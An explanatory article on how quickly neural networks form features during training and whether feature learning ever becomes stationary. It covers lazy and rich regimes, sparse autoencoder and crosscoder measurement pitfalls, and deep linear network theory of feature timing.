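# How fast neural networks form features, and whether feature learning ever settles

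## What would it mean for feature learning to be stationary?

Feature learning is the process by which a neural network builds internal detectors for patterns in its data during training. An image network may develop detectors for curves or dog heads, and a language model may develop one for whether a noun is singular or plural. These detectors appear at different times and can later strengthen, shift or vanish. Researchers have measured how long such changes take, and some have asked whether they ever stop. The answer depends a good deal on the definitions of "feature" and "stop", which vary across the literature.

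### How a network trains

A neural network is a chain of simple mathematical operations that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those operations, and a large language model has billions of them. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes while turning a particular input into an output. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these values. Activations vary with the input, while the weights are the same for every input and change only during training.

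Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is low when the outputs are good. Gradient descent lowers the loss by many small adjustments. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move against that direction. Each application of the rule is a step, and a full pass through the training data is an epoch. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Many runs also vary η according to a schedule, often ending close to zero.

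A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one training step. The widely studied Pythia language models come with 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at first and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). Most research on how features change over training compares checkpoints like these, so it can't detect a change that appears and disappears between two of them.

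### What counts as a feature

The most common meaning of "feature" comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what trained networks compute. There, a feature is a pattern in the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent words. Some embeddings have a "gender" direction, so that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". If features 1, 2 and so on have directions W₁, W₂, … and are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Directions describe features better than single neurons do because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and because a layer can hold more features than it has neurons if few are active at a time. During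 training, a feature in this sense can change in direction, strength or both, and tools such as the one in *Learning to Read Out* (2026) track the two separately across checkpoints.

Theorists who work with small, solvable networks often use "feature learning" to mean that a network's first-layer weights turn towards the input directions that determine the correct answer. They build a task with only a few such directions and check whether the weights turn towards them. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023) studies feature learning this way. Progress can then be measured as an angle, but only if the right directions are known beforehand, and nobody knows them for natural language.

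The third meaning uses the tangent kernel, a matrix of numbers, one for each pair of examples. Suppose the network takes a gradient step on example x′ alone. The weights move along the gradient of the output at x′, and the output on some other example x changes, to first order, in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

where f is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to the weights. If K is large for two photographs of cats, training on one of them shifts the output on the other. The gradients play the role of features, and feature learning means that K itself changes during training, which researchers can check by computing it at successive checkpoints. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) adds a stricter version, in which the kernel must also become better aligned with the task than it was at the start. A kernel could go on changing long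 after its alignment had stopped improving, so even these two closely related definitions could give different dates for the end of feature learning.

A network can be stationary in one of the three senses but not in another. If a neuron's incoming weights double in size without changing direction, its alignment with any direction in the data stays the same, but the tangent kernel changes because it depends on the size of the weights. Rotating all the activations of a linear layer, and applying the reverse rotation to the weights that take them as input, changes every feature direction but leaves the outputs and the kernel exactly the same.

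There is no settled definition of a feature. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that "satisfying formal definitions are elusive", and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the loose terminology to real disagreement about whether neurons, directions or larger circuits are the right unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows a feature to be any geometric structure in the activations, provided that altering it changes the related behaviour. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) points out that the interpretability definitions mostly lack mathematical precision, while the kernel definition is precise but hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and thought it unwise to commit to one too early. There is little common ground, but according to Simon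 and colleagues, everyone agrees that feature learning at least requires the hidden activations on a given input to move away from their initial values.

### Lazy and rich training

A network can learn its task almost perfectly while its features stay as they were at random initialisation. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. The opposite, in which internal features change substantially, is called rich training.

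A small experiment makes the difference visible. A "teacher" network with three neurons generates the correct answers, and a "student" network with 200 neurons has to match them. The inputs are points in a plane, so each neuron's incoming weights form an arrow that one can draw. The student computes

f(x) = (α/n) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

with n = 200, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero and α is a fixed multiplier on the output. Simon and colleagues ran this with two values of α. With α = 0.1 the student's arrows grew and gathered around the teacher's directions, so that the network had found the features that generated the data. With α = 30 the arrows hardly moved, yet the loss still fell.

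Why should a multiplier on the output decide this? If the output is large for given weights, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to correct it. Over so short a distance the gradients ∇f barely change, the tangent kernel stays fixed, and the network behaves like a linear model built on whatever features its random initial weights happened to provide. Chizat and colleagues made the argument quantitative. For squared error, training is lazy when

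(distance from the target) × (curvature of f) ÷ (slope of f)²

is much smaller than one, with curvature and slope taken with respect to the weights at the start. Multiplying f by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², so the whole expression shrinks like 1/α, as long as the initial output does not grow along with α.

In Chizat and colleagues' version of the teacher experiment, both lazy and non-lazy training brought the training loss close to zero, but in 100 dimensions the student did worse on new data the lazier its training was. They also found that their image networks lost accuracy in the lazy regime, and concluded that laziness is unlikely to explain the success of deep learning. But lazy training does occur in practice. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained language model, is close to lazy.

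The lazy and rich regimes are two ends of a continuum. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses the output scale to control how much feature learning takes place, and finds a two-way split too coarse. At the lazy end, features never move and so are trivially stationary from the first step, which means the question of stationarity is only interesting when training is at least somewhat rich.

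### Three senses of "stationary"

In the plainest sense, feature learning is stationary when the features no longer change. It can also be stationary in the sense that the features keep changing at a constant rate.

The third sense comes from statistical physics and is weaker. A process is statistically stationary if the amount of change over an interval depends on how long the interval is and not on when it begins. *Comparing Dynamics* (2018) applies the idea to the weights of a network through the mean-square displacement

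Δ(s, s+d) = (1/M) Σ (wᵢ(s) − wᵢ(s+d))²

the average squared distance that the M weights travel in the d steps after step s. If Δ depends only on d, the movement is statistically stationary. A random walk passes this test. A weight that moves up or down by a fixed amount at random on every step has an average squared displacement proportional to d, wherever one starts the clock. It is never at rest and has no steady direction, but its past and its future look alike. (Mathematicians would say that it has stationary increments, and keep the bare word "stationary" for something stricter.) Features at rest and features in steady change pass the test too.

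A system that fails this test typically shows what physicists call aging, which means that the older it is, the longer it takes to move a given distance. Window glass and other disordered materials do this. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) describes aging as a state in which a system keeps evolving, ever more slowly, without settling. It also distinguishes two timescales. Over short intervals, the slow variables barely change and the system looks stationary. The aging shows only over intervals comparable to the system's age, so an observer with a short record can easily mistake an aging system for a stationary one.

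### Slowing without a characteristic time

One kind of slowing matters especially, because it looks like two different things on two different plots. Suppose that the features change at a rate of c/t at step t, for some constant c. Then the total change between step t and step 2t is

∫ c/u du, from u = t to u = 2t, which equals c ln 2t − c ln t = c ln 2 ≈ 0.69c

Each doubling of training time changes the features by the same amount, regardless of the starting step. For example, they change as much between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 100,000 and 200,000. This is scale-free slowing, and no particular step marks the end of learning.

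If a process changes at a rate of c/t at step t, most of the change comes early. In a run of 143,000 steps, counted from step 1, about 61% of the change happens in the first 1% of the run and only about 6% in the second half. Plotted against the logarithm of the step number, however, the cumulative change is a straight line. If τ = ln t is the clock, the rate of change per unit of τ is t × c/t = c, a constant. The process is therefore aging when time is measured in steps but changing steadily when time is measured in log steps, and no measurement of the network could determine which description is true.

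Feature learning at a rate of c/t never stops, because the accumulated change, c ln t, grows without limit. The features approach a final state if the rate falls faster, for example as c/t², because the change still to come after step t is then only c/t. If the rate falls more slowly, for example as c/√t, each doubling of t brings more change than the one before. Telling these cases apart requires measurements over many steps. Over the 1,000 steps after step 100,000, a c/t rate drops by just 1%, which most measurements could not distinguish from a constant rate.

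A pattern close to c/t has appeared in real networks. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) tracked how far an image network's weights moved from their starting point during the early phase of training at a high learning rate. The distance grew like log t for every batch size they tried, whereas in a random walk on a flat loss surface it would have grown like √t. Between steps 1,000 and 100,000, √t increases tenfold and log t increases by two-thirds. The study measured only the weights' net distance from the start, so it is indirect evidence about features.

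There is also a reason to expect logarithmic time to suit language. Each additional word of context helps a model predict the next word less, with the benefit falling as a power of the context length. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, argue from this that after T steps the useful signal is spread over a period of order T. They built an optimizer whose memory of past gradients lengthens during training, so that it averages over about the same fraction of the run throughout. This memory has constant length when measured in τ = log t. The optimizer improved compute efficiency by up to 40% over well-tuned AdamW, a widely used optimizer. This is decent evidence that log time is a natural clock for the gradients, though the natural clock for features might be different.

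### Stationary data do not make a stationary process

Data are stationary if every training step draws its examples from the same distribution. The update rule doesn't guarantee that learning from such data will also become stationary. The gradient ∇L(θ) depends on the weights, so it changes as they move, even when the data and the loss function stay fixed.

*Comparing Dynamics* shows that a single training run can pass through three statistical regimes with nothing altered from outside. The experiments trained several networks on fixed sets of images at a constant learning rate. At first the loss stayed flat, and the displacement of the weights did not depend on the starting step. Then the loss began to fall and the weights aged, meaning that their displacement did depend on the starting step. Once the training loss was close to zero, the aging stopped and the movement became almost stationary,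 after a correction for the changing amount of noise in the gradients. The deepest network, with 18 hidden layers, did not run long enough to show this last regime cleanly.

Each training step is proportional to the learning rate η, so a schedule that decays η to zero stops the features from changing, even if they would otherwise have continued to. Evidence that features settle by themselves therefore has to come from training at a constant learning rate.

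Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, examined the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens, mostly of program code. At positions where Python's grammar determines the next token, the loss reached its floor within the first 4% of training. The neurons that responded most to each piece of grammar were still changing at the last checkpoint, although ever more slowly. Over gaps of 50,000 to 100,000 steps, the share of them that was replaced, beyond measurement noise, fell from 0.53 to 0.35. Because the turnover was slowing, the neurons were not even statistically stationary. Wilam takes the term from neuroscience, where representational drift means that the neurons carrying a representation change while behaviour stays the same. In machine learning, "drift" often means a change in the data instead.

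## How can one tell when a feature forms or changes?

A neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training, so Wilam could compare the same neurons at two checkpoints of the code model. A feature has no fixed position to identify it. To tell when a feature formed, a researcher has to look for it in the activations at several checkpoints and then decide whether what turned up at each one is the same feature. The main tools for this are sparse autoencoders, crosscoders and linear probes, and each can show a feature appearing or vanishing when no such change has happened in the network.

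### Matching separate sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network, whose weights stay frozen. For the activations h at one layer, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, turns h, a list of perhaps 768 numbers, into a much longer list z, the code, and σ sets nearly all of the code's entries to zero. The second line, the decoder, computes ĥ, an approximation of h, from the few entries that remain. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping the code sparse. Each entry of the code is a candidate feature. Its value is the strength of the feature on this input, and the corresponding column of W_dec is the feature's direction. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary.

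One way to tell when features form or change is to fit a sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint and compare the dictionaries. Their entries come in arbitrary order, so feature 7 in one may correspond to feature 30,112 in the next. The Hungarian algorithm pairs features one to one to make the total similarity as high as possible. Because it pairs even features that are unlike each other, a threshold is needed to reject poor matches. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used this method on seven checkpoints of two Pythia models. They measured the correlation between two features' activations over 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and accepted matches with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched feature as born if it was in the later checkpoint and dead if it was in the earlier one.

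Two dictionaries can differ greatly even if the network hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. A feature counted as shared if comparing encoder directions and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. If the two Pythia dictionaries had been labelled "step 1,000" and "step 2,000", 58% of the features would have seemed to disappear between those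 steps, and as many new ones would have seemed to form.

This background rate of mismatches depends on how the dictionaries are trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each dictionary with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup on the Gemma-2-2B model, the share of strictly matched features was 2% after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although even the smallest amount of data gave reconstructions not much worse than the reference. A dictionary can therefore pass the usual quality check and still be a poor basis for counting the features that form or disappear. Stecher and colleagues trained each of their dictionaries on 4,000 batches of 64, far below 5 million, though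 they matched features by activations, which is a different and perhaps more lenient test.

A shared seed causes the opposite error. Paulo and Belrose note that every sparse autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and that earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of the collection probably depended on this. The choice of score also matters. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three scores: the average similarity of each feature to its nearest neighbour, the share of features with a neighbour above 0.7, and the strict test that Paulo and Belrose used.

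A feature can fail to match even when the network hasn't changed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in seed. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but few features were near that average, since many reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Deleting four times as many unstable features as stable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction.

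Together, though, the unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace of the activations in every run. Two perpendicular axes can describe every point in a plane, and they still can after being rotated. Similarly, a new dictionary may describe the same subspace with different directions, so that its features don't match the old ones even though the network still represents the same information. Important features are mostly stable, so estimates of when they form should be fairly reliable. Total counts of births and deaths are less reliable because they include the unstable features. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to letting the encoder and decoder point in different directions, and finds that aligning them makes runs with different seeds agree more.

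### Crosscoders

A crosscoder makes matching unnecessary by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, ran the same text through 32 checkpoints of a Pythia model and recorded the activations a_t(x) of one layer at every checkpoint t. Each checkpoint has its own encoder E_t, and the encoders' outputs add up to a single code:

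f(x) = σ(Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b)

Each checkpoint also has its own decoder D_t, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared code:

â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + b_t

Feature 7 is then the same entry of the code at every checkpoint, but its decoder direction and norm can change between checkpoints.

The decoder norm can stand for a feature's presence because of the way the crosscoder is trained. Its loss is

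Σ_t |a_t(x) − â_t(x)|² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω(fᵢ(x) · |D_t,i|)

where |D_t,i| is the decoder norm of feature i at checkpoint t, and Ω is a penalty that grows with the feature's contribution. Suppose that a feature for plural nouns has strength 2 on the word "keys", and that the network has no such feature at step 100. The code is shared, so it contains that 2 at step 100 as well. With a decoder norm of 1 there, the crosscoder would add a vector of length 2 that corresponds to nothing in the activations. The squared error would rise by about 4 and the penalty would rise too. Both fall if the norm at step 100 shrinks towards zero, so training shrinks it. A rising decoder norm then marks a feature forming, and a turning decoder direction marks a feature changing.

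Only the shape of a feature's decoder norm curve is meaningful. Doubling the feature's strength in the code and halving its decoder norm at every checkpoint leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so the heights of two features' curves can't be compared. *Learning to Read Out* therefore divides each curve by its own maximum.

Crosscoders sometimes represent one lasting concept as several features, each present for only part of training, an error that Ge and colleagues call temporal feature splitting. They found three features in one crosscoder that all responded to long stretches of repeated text. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly, and their periods didn't overlap. Any one of them, viewed alone, would look like a feature that the network learned and then lost. But exactly one of the three was present at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, so the concept had persisted in the network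 while the crosscoder divided it among three features. The concept was split into more features as the dictionary size increased from 6,144 to 98,304. Ge and colleagues describe such cases as rare and mostly confined to features that are active very often. They suspect that the activation pattern does shift slightly over training, in which case the split exaggerates a real change.

A crosscoder could also merge unrelated features into one. Ge and colleagues argue that a merged feature would activate on unrelated inputs and worsen the reconstruction, and they saw no sign of merging when they checked how interpretable the features were. The overall results were nearly the same with 16 checkpoints as with 32, with most features starting to form at around step 1,000.

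### Linear probes

A probe starts from a label that a person has chosen, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. It computes

p = sigmoid(w · a + b)

from the activations a, where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the subject is plural. The researcher fits w and b on some sentences and measures accuracy on others. Repeating this at each checkpoint shows when the distinction becomes decodable. There is nothing to match, because the label stays the same, but probes can only find features that someone thought to look for.

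To check their crosscoder, Ge and colleagues trained a probe for each feature and checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The probe's error tended to be smaller when the decoder norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87. This is good evidence that the norm tracks how clearly a checkpoint represents a feature.

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Learning to Read Out*, probes on the untrained Pythia-6.9B identified the larger of two numbers 86% of the time. An untrained network still gives each number distinctive activations, and a probe can learn from its training examples how large each number is. So only the gain over step 0 is evidence of learning. The study also ran probes on the words of the prompt alone, on random numbers and on shuffled labels, to rule out other shortcuts.

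### What a model encodes and what it outputs

The simplest way to date a capability is to note when the model starts to give correct answers. *Learning to Read Out* shows a problem with this. A language model computes its scores for the next token, the logits, by multiplying its last hidden state h by the readout, a matrix with one row w for each token in the vocabulary. Training changes the readout along with everything else. Between two checkpoints, the score of a token changes by

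Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout and the third from both changing together. Suppose h and w are single numbers instead of vectors, and h goes from 1 to 2 while w goes from 1 to 3. The score rises from 1 to 6, and the three terms contribute 1, 2 and 2. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell how much of the increase of 5 came from each term.

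The study separated the terms by decoding one checkpoint's hidden states with another checkpoint's readout, which it calls a readout swap. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden state of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scores "is" above "are" when decoded with the readout from that step, but "are" above "is" with the final readout. The study ran these swaps on Pythia and some small models trained for the purpose. For OLMo-2-7B, which is from a different family, it examined only how the readout developed.

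The study fitted crosscoders to the rows of the readout at 32 checkpoints instead of to activations, which requires no text. It then combined six measures of change, including how much the decoder norms changed and how far the decoder directions turned, into one score for each stretch of training over which the step count roughly triples. In all three Pythia models, the score was highest between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. As a control, the study shifted each of the six measures in time independently, 200 times. No shifted version scored as high for Pythia-160M or Pythia-1B, but about 4% did for Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo-2-7B, the highest score came at a similar point, 1% to 3% of the way through its main training stage, but 12% of the shifted versions matched it, so that result may be chance.

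The timing of this window is more reliable than the histories of the features within it. Of 21 dictionaries fitted to Pythia readouts with different sizes, seeds and sparsity penalties, 20 gave the same window. But the share of Pythia-160M features that peaked early and then decayed ranged from 7% to 46%, depending mainly on the sparsity penalty. In Pythia-1B the share was 24%, but it fell to 0.02% when the dictionary was fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 on. Probes for 35 categories of word meaning, such as nouns for animals, provide independent evidence of early change in the readout rows of Pythia-160M. All 35 categories became decodable by step 1,000, and 33 improved most between steps 128 and 1,000.

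Hidden states can contain the relevant information before the model's outputs reflect it. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe identified whether the subject of a simple sentence was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, up from 60% at step 0. The model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance, 50%. The delay was short, since the model's choices had improved by the next checkpoint examined, step 1,000, and by step 2,000 both were at 100%. On other tasks, the model was still behind the probe at the end of training. With sentences like "The author that admires the senators", the final model chose the right verb form in 75% of cases, while the probe was 100% accurate.

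A slow readout doesn't fully explain the gap at step 512. The study also applied readouts from other intermediate checkpoints to the same hidden states, and even the best stayed at chance. The hidden states encoded grammatical number along a direction that none of these readouts used to separate "is" from "are". The final readout raised accuracy on Pythia-1B's step-1,000 states from 80% to 92.5%. But when it was rotated to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy was only 57%, so the gain depended on how the two sets of axes happened to align.

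Clearer evidence of a lagging readout comes from ordinary next-token prediction in Pythia-1B. Replacing the readout at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms), and the same replacement at step 512 lowered it by 0.15 nats. But only 2.3% of the test text was English, while Pythia's training data are overwhelmingly English. On the English text, the best swap lowered the loss by 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. The readout therefore lags much more on languages that were rare in the training data than on English.

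To test whether the readout's learning speed matters, the study trained four models with 31 million parameters from the same initial weights on the same 10 billion tokens. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the normal rate. The fourth used the normal rate but had a warmup half as long. Warmup is the initial period in which the learning rate climbs to its maximum.

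| Readout learning rate | Warmup (steps) | Median step at which features peak | Step of largest change in decoder norms | Probe no longer ahead of outputs by step | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 1,430 | 128 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 3.41 |
| 1× | 1,430 | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.38 |
| 4× | 1,430 | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | 3.37 |
| 1× | 715 | 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.35 |

The probe in these runs predicted how common the next token would be. With a faster readout, features peaked earlier and the outputs caught up sooner. In the run with the slowest readout, hidden states from step 256 gave a loss 0.91 nats lower with the readout from step 512 than with their own, and this gain remained after the rotation. In the run with the fastest readout, every checkpoint did best with its own readout. At step 128, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats lower than the normal run's and 2.08 nats lower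 than the slowest run's, but the final losses were nearly equal.

Halving the warmup changed neither timing measure. Pythia's warmup ends at step 1,430, inside the window of reorganisation, so it would otherwise be a plausible cause. However, most of the saved checkpoints were at powers of two, so a shift of much less than a factor of two could have gone unnoticed. Each condition also had only one training run, and the readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with 10% in Pythia-1B. The experiment does show that changing a training setting can shift when a capability appears in the outputs while hardly affecting the end result.

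### How checkpoint spacing can imitate slowing

Public checkpoints are rarely evenly spaced, and longer intervals leave more time for change. In three of the four small runs in *Learning to Read Out*, the decoder directions seemed to turn most near the end of training. But that change was measured over about 1,600 steps, while the previous interval was fewer than 450, so the paper did not base its claims about timing on the late increase.

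Dividing turnover by the length of the interval to correct for this can produce the opposite error. Suppose that half of all features fail to match across any interval, whatever its length. Over 1,000 steps, the turnover per step is 0.5/1,000, or 5×10⁻⁴. Over 40,000 steps, it is 0.5/40,000, or 1.25×10⁻⁵. Turnover per step appears to have fallen 40-fold, but only because the checkpoints are further apart. The assumption is plausible, because 58% of features failed to match in Paulo and Belrose's experiment with no training steps in between.

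Perfect matching wouldn't remove the problem. If every feature had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of being replaced at each step, about 63% of the original features would be gone after 1,000 steps and practically all after 40,000. Dividing by the number of steps would give a turnover of 6.3×10⁻⁴ per step in the first case and 2.5×10⁻⁵ in the second, an apparent 25-fold drop although the true rate stayed constant.

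Checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on are especially misleading. The interval that starts at step t is t steps long, so a constant mismatch of one half gives a rate of 0.5/t. Noise alone can therefore produce the c/t pattern of scale-free slowing.

Stecher and colleagues report that features form, die and reorganise about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Their checkpoints are at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. Because the first interval is much shorter than the others, the rate per step would fall 28-fold between it and the average of the rest even if every interval had the same share of mismatched features. Some of the slowing is real, though. In Pythia-160M, their count of births, which weights each feature by the number of tokens it is active on, fell from 1.29 million in the first interval to 0.15 million in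 the second, although the second was nine times as long. The slowing is well supported, but the factor of 40 is not a reliable measure of its size.

One better way to measure a slowdown is to compare intervals of equal length at different points in training. Another is to fit two dictionaries with different seeds to the same checkpoint, which shows how many mismatches occur without any training, and to count only the mismatches beyond that number. Kernel velocity avoids matching altogether, because each entry of the tangent kernel describes a pair of examples, not a feature. It also helps to check the checkpoints themselves. On Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 47,000, the loss is 2.50 nats with the model's readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with the readout from step 116,000, and 2.95 with the readout from step 130,000. Pythia-160M shows no such spike, which suggests that the step-116,000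 checkpoint of Pythia-1B is faulty.

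## What sets the time a feature takes to form?

Measurements can date a feature, but they don't explain why it formed then and not ten times earlier or later. The simplest model that gives an answer is the deep linear network, an ordinary neural network without its nonlinear operations. With two weight matrices, its output for an input x is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second one changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives formulas for the whole course of training.

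### Features as modes

Suppose that the inputs are whitened, meaning that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With squared error as the loss, all that the network can learn is then contained in the input-output correlation matrix Σ, the average of yxᵀ over the training data, where y is the correct output. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

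Each term is a mode, which is this model's version of a feature. A mode links an input pattern v to an output pattern u, and the singular value s measures the strength of the link. The input patterns are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output patterns.

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a small example in which a network predicts the properties of four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four items share one property, the two animals share another (they can move), the two plants share a third (they have roots), and each item has one of its own, such as flying or having petals. For a table with 1 where an item has a property and 0 where it doesn't, the strongest mode has singular value √7 and covers what all the items have in common. The next, with singular value √3, separates animals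 from plants. The last two, each with singular value 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

### The learning curve of one feature

Suppose also that the initial weights line up with the modes, so that each mode has its own channel through the hidden layer. The first matrix transmits a given mode with weight c and the second with weight d, so its strength in the network is a = cd. The mode contributes ½(s − cd)² to the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a pair of differential equations:

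τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

The constant τ is the inverse of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, a time of τ corresponds to 1,000 steps. By the product rule, the strength a changes according to

τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a)

If c and d start out equal, they stay equal, so c² and d² are both a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor s − a is the error that remains. The factor 2a makes a weak feature grow slowly, because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weight. This factor is also the mode's tangent kernel, because it equals c² + d², the squared length of the gradient of cd. The kernel therefore grows with the feature, so training is in the rich regime.

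To solve the equation, move everything containing a to one side and use 1/(a(s − a)) = (1/s)(1/a + 1/(s − a)). Integrating from the initial strength a₀ gives the time needed to reach strength a:

t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

Solving for a gives an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The feature reaches half of its final strength when a = s/2, at time

t½ = (τ/2s) ln((s − a₀)/a₀)

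The table gives the results for three features with τ = 1.

| Singular value s | Time to 10% of final strength (a₀ = 0.001) | Time from 10% to 90% | Time to half strength (a₀ = 0.001) | Time to half strength (a₀ = 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.04 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.10 | 1.90 | 3.63 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 2.20 | 3.45 | 6.91 |

Stronger features form earlier. When the feature with s = 4 is at half its final strength, the one with s = 2 has reached only 3% of its final strength, and the one with s = 1 less than 1%.

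The time a feature takes to form consists of a wait and a rise. The rise from 10% to 90% takes (τ/2s) ln 81, whatever the initial strength a₀. The wait grows with ln(1/a₀), so every tenfold reduction in a₀ adds 1.15τ/s to it. As a₀ goes to zero, the rise shrinks to a negligible fraction of the total, and the feature seems to appear suddenly after a long period without progress. Reducing a₀ also spreads the features further apart in time, because it lengthens the wait more for weak features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that when the initial strength is infinitesimal, one mode is always fully learned while the next weaker one is still negligible.

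The feature grows exponentially throughout the wait, roughly as a₀e^(2st/τ), but it starts so small that the loss barely changes. When a feature counts as formed therefore depends on the threshold chosen, and on whether it is measured in the hidden layer or the output. A mode's strength in the hidden activations is proportional to √a, so when the output has 10% of its final strength, the hidden layer already has 32%. Probes in Pythia also detected features before the outputs showed them, but by a larger margin that had other causes too.

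### One layer or many

A shallow network, with a single weight matrix, has no factor of 2a. Its modes follow

τ db/dt = s − b

so that b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) from a start at zero. There is no wait, and every mode reaches half strength at τ ln 2 ≈ 0.69τ, whatever its singular value. The order in which features form is thus a product of depth as well as of the data.

With L weight matrices of equal initial strength, the equation becomes

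τ da/dt = L a^(2−2/L) (s − a)

The exponent on a is 0 for one matrix, 1 for two and 4/3 for three, and it approaches 2 as L grows. A higher exponent makes growth from a small start much slower. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) distinguishes three cases: with one matrix, the time a feature takes to form doesn't depend on its initial strength; with two, it grows logarithmically as that strength shrinks; and with more, it grows as a power law. The next table compares these cases for a feature with s = 1 and τ = 1.

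| Weight matrices | Time to half strength (a₀ = 0.001) | Time to half strength (a₀ = 0.000001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.45 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 500 |

In their 2013 paper, however, Saxe and colleagues calculated that a very deep network is slower than a two-matrix one by only a finite amount, even though it needs a smaller learning rate to stay stable. The delay is inversely proportional to the initial strength of the mode. They also trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers of neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, starting from aligned weights and tuning the learning rate for each depth. The training time levelled off as depth increased.

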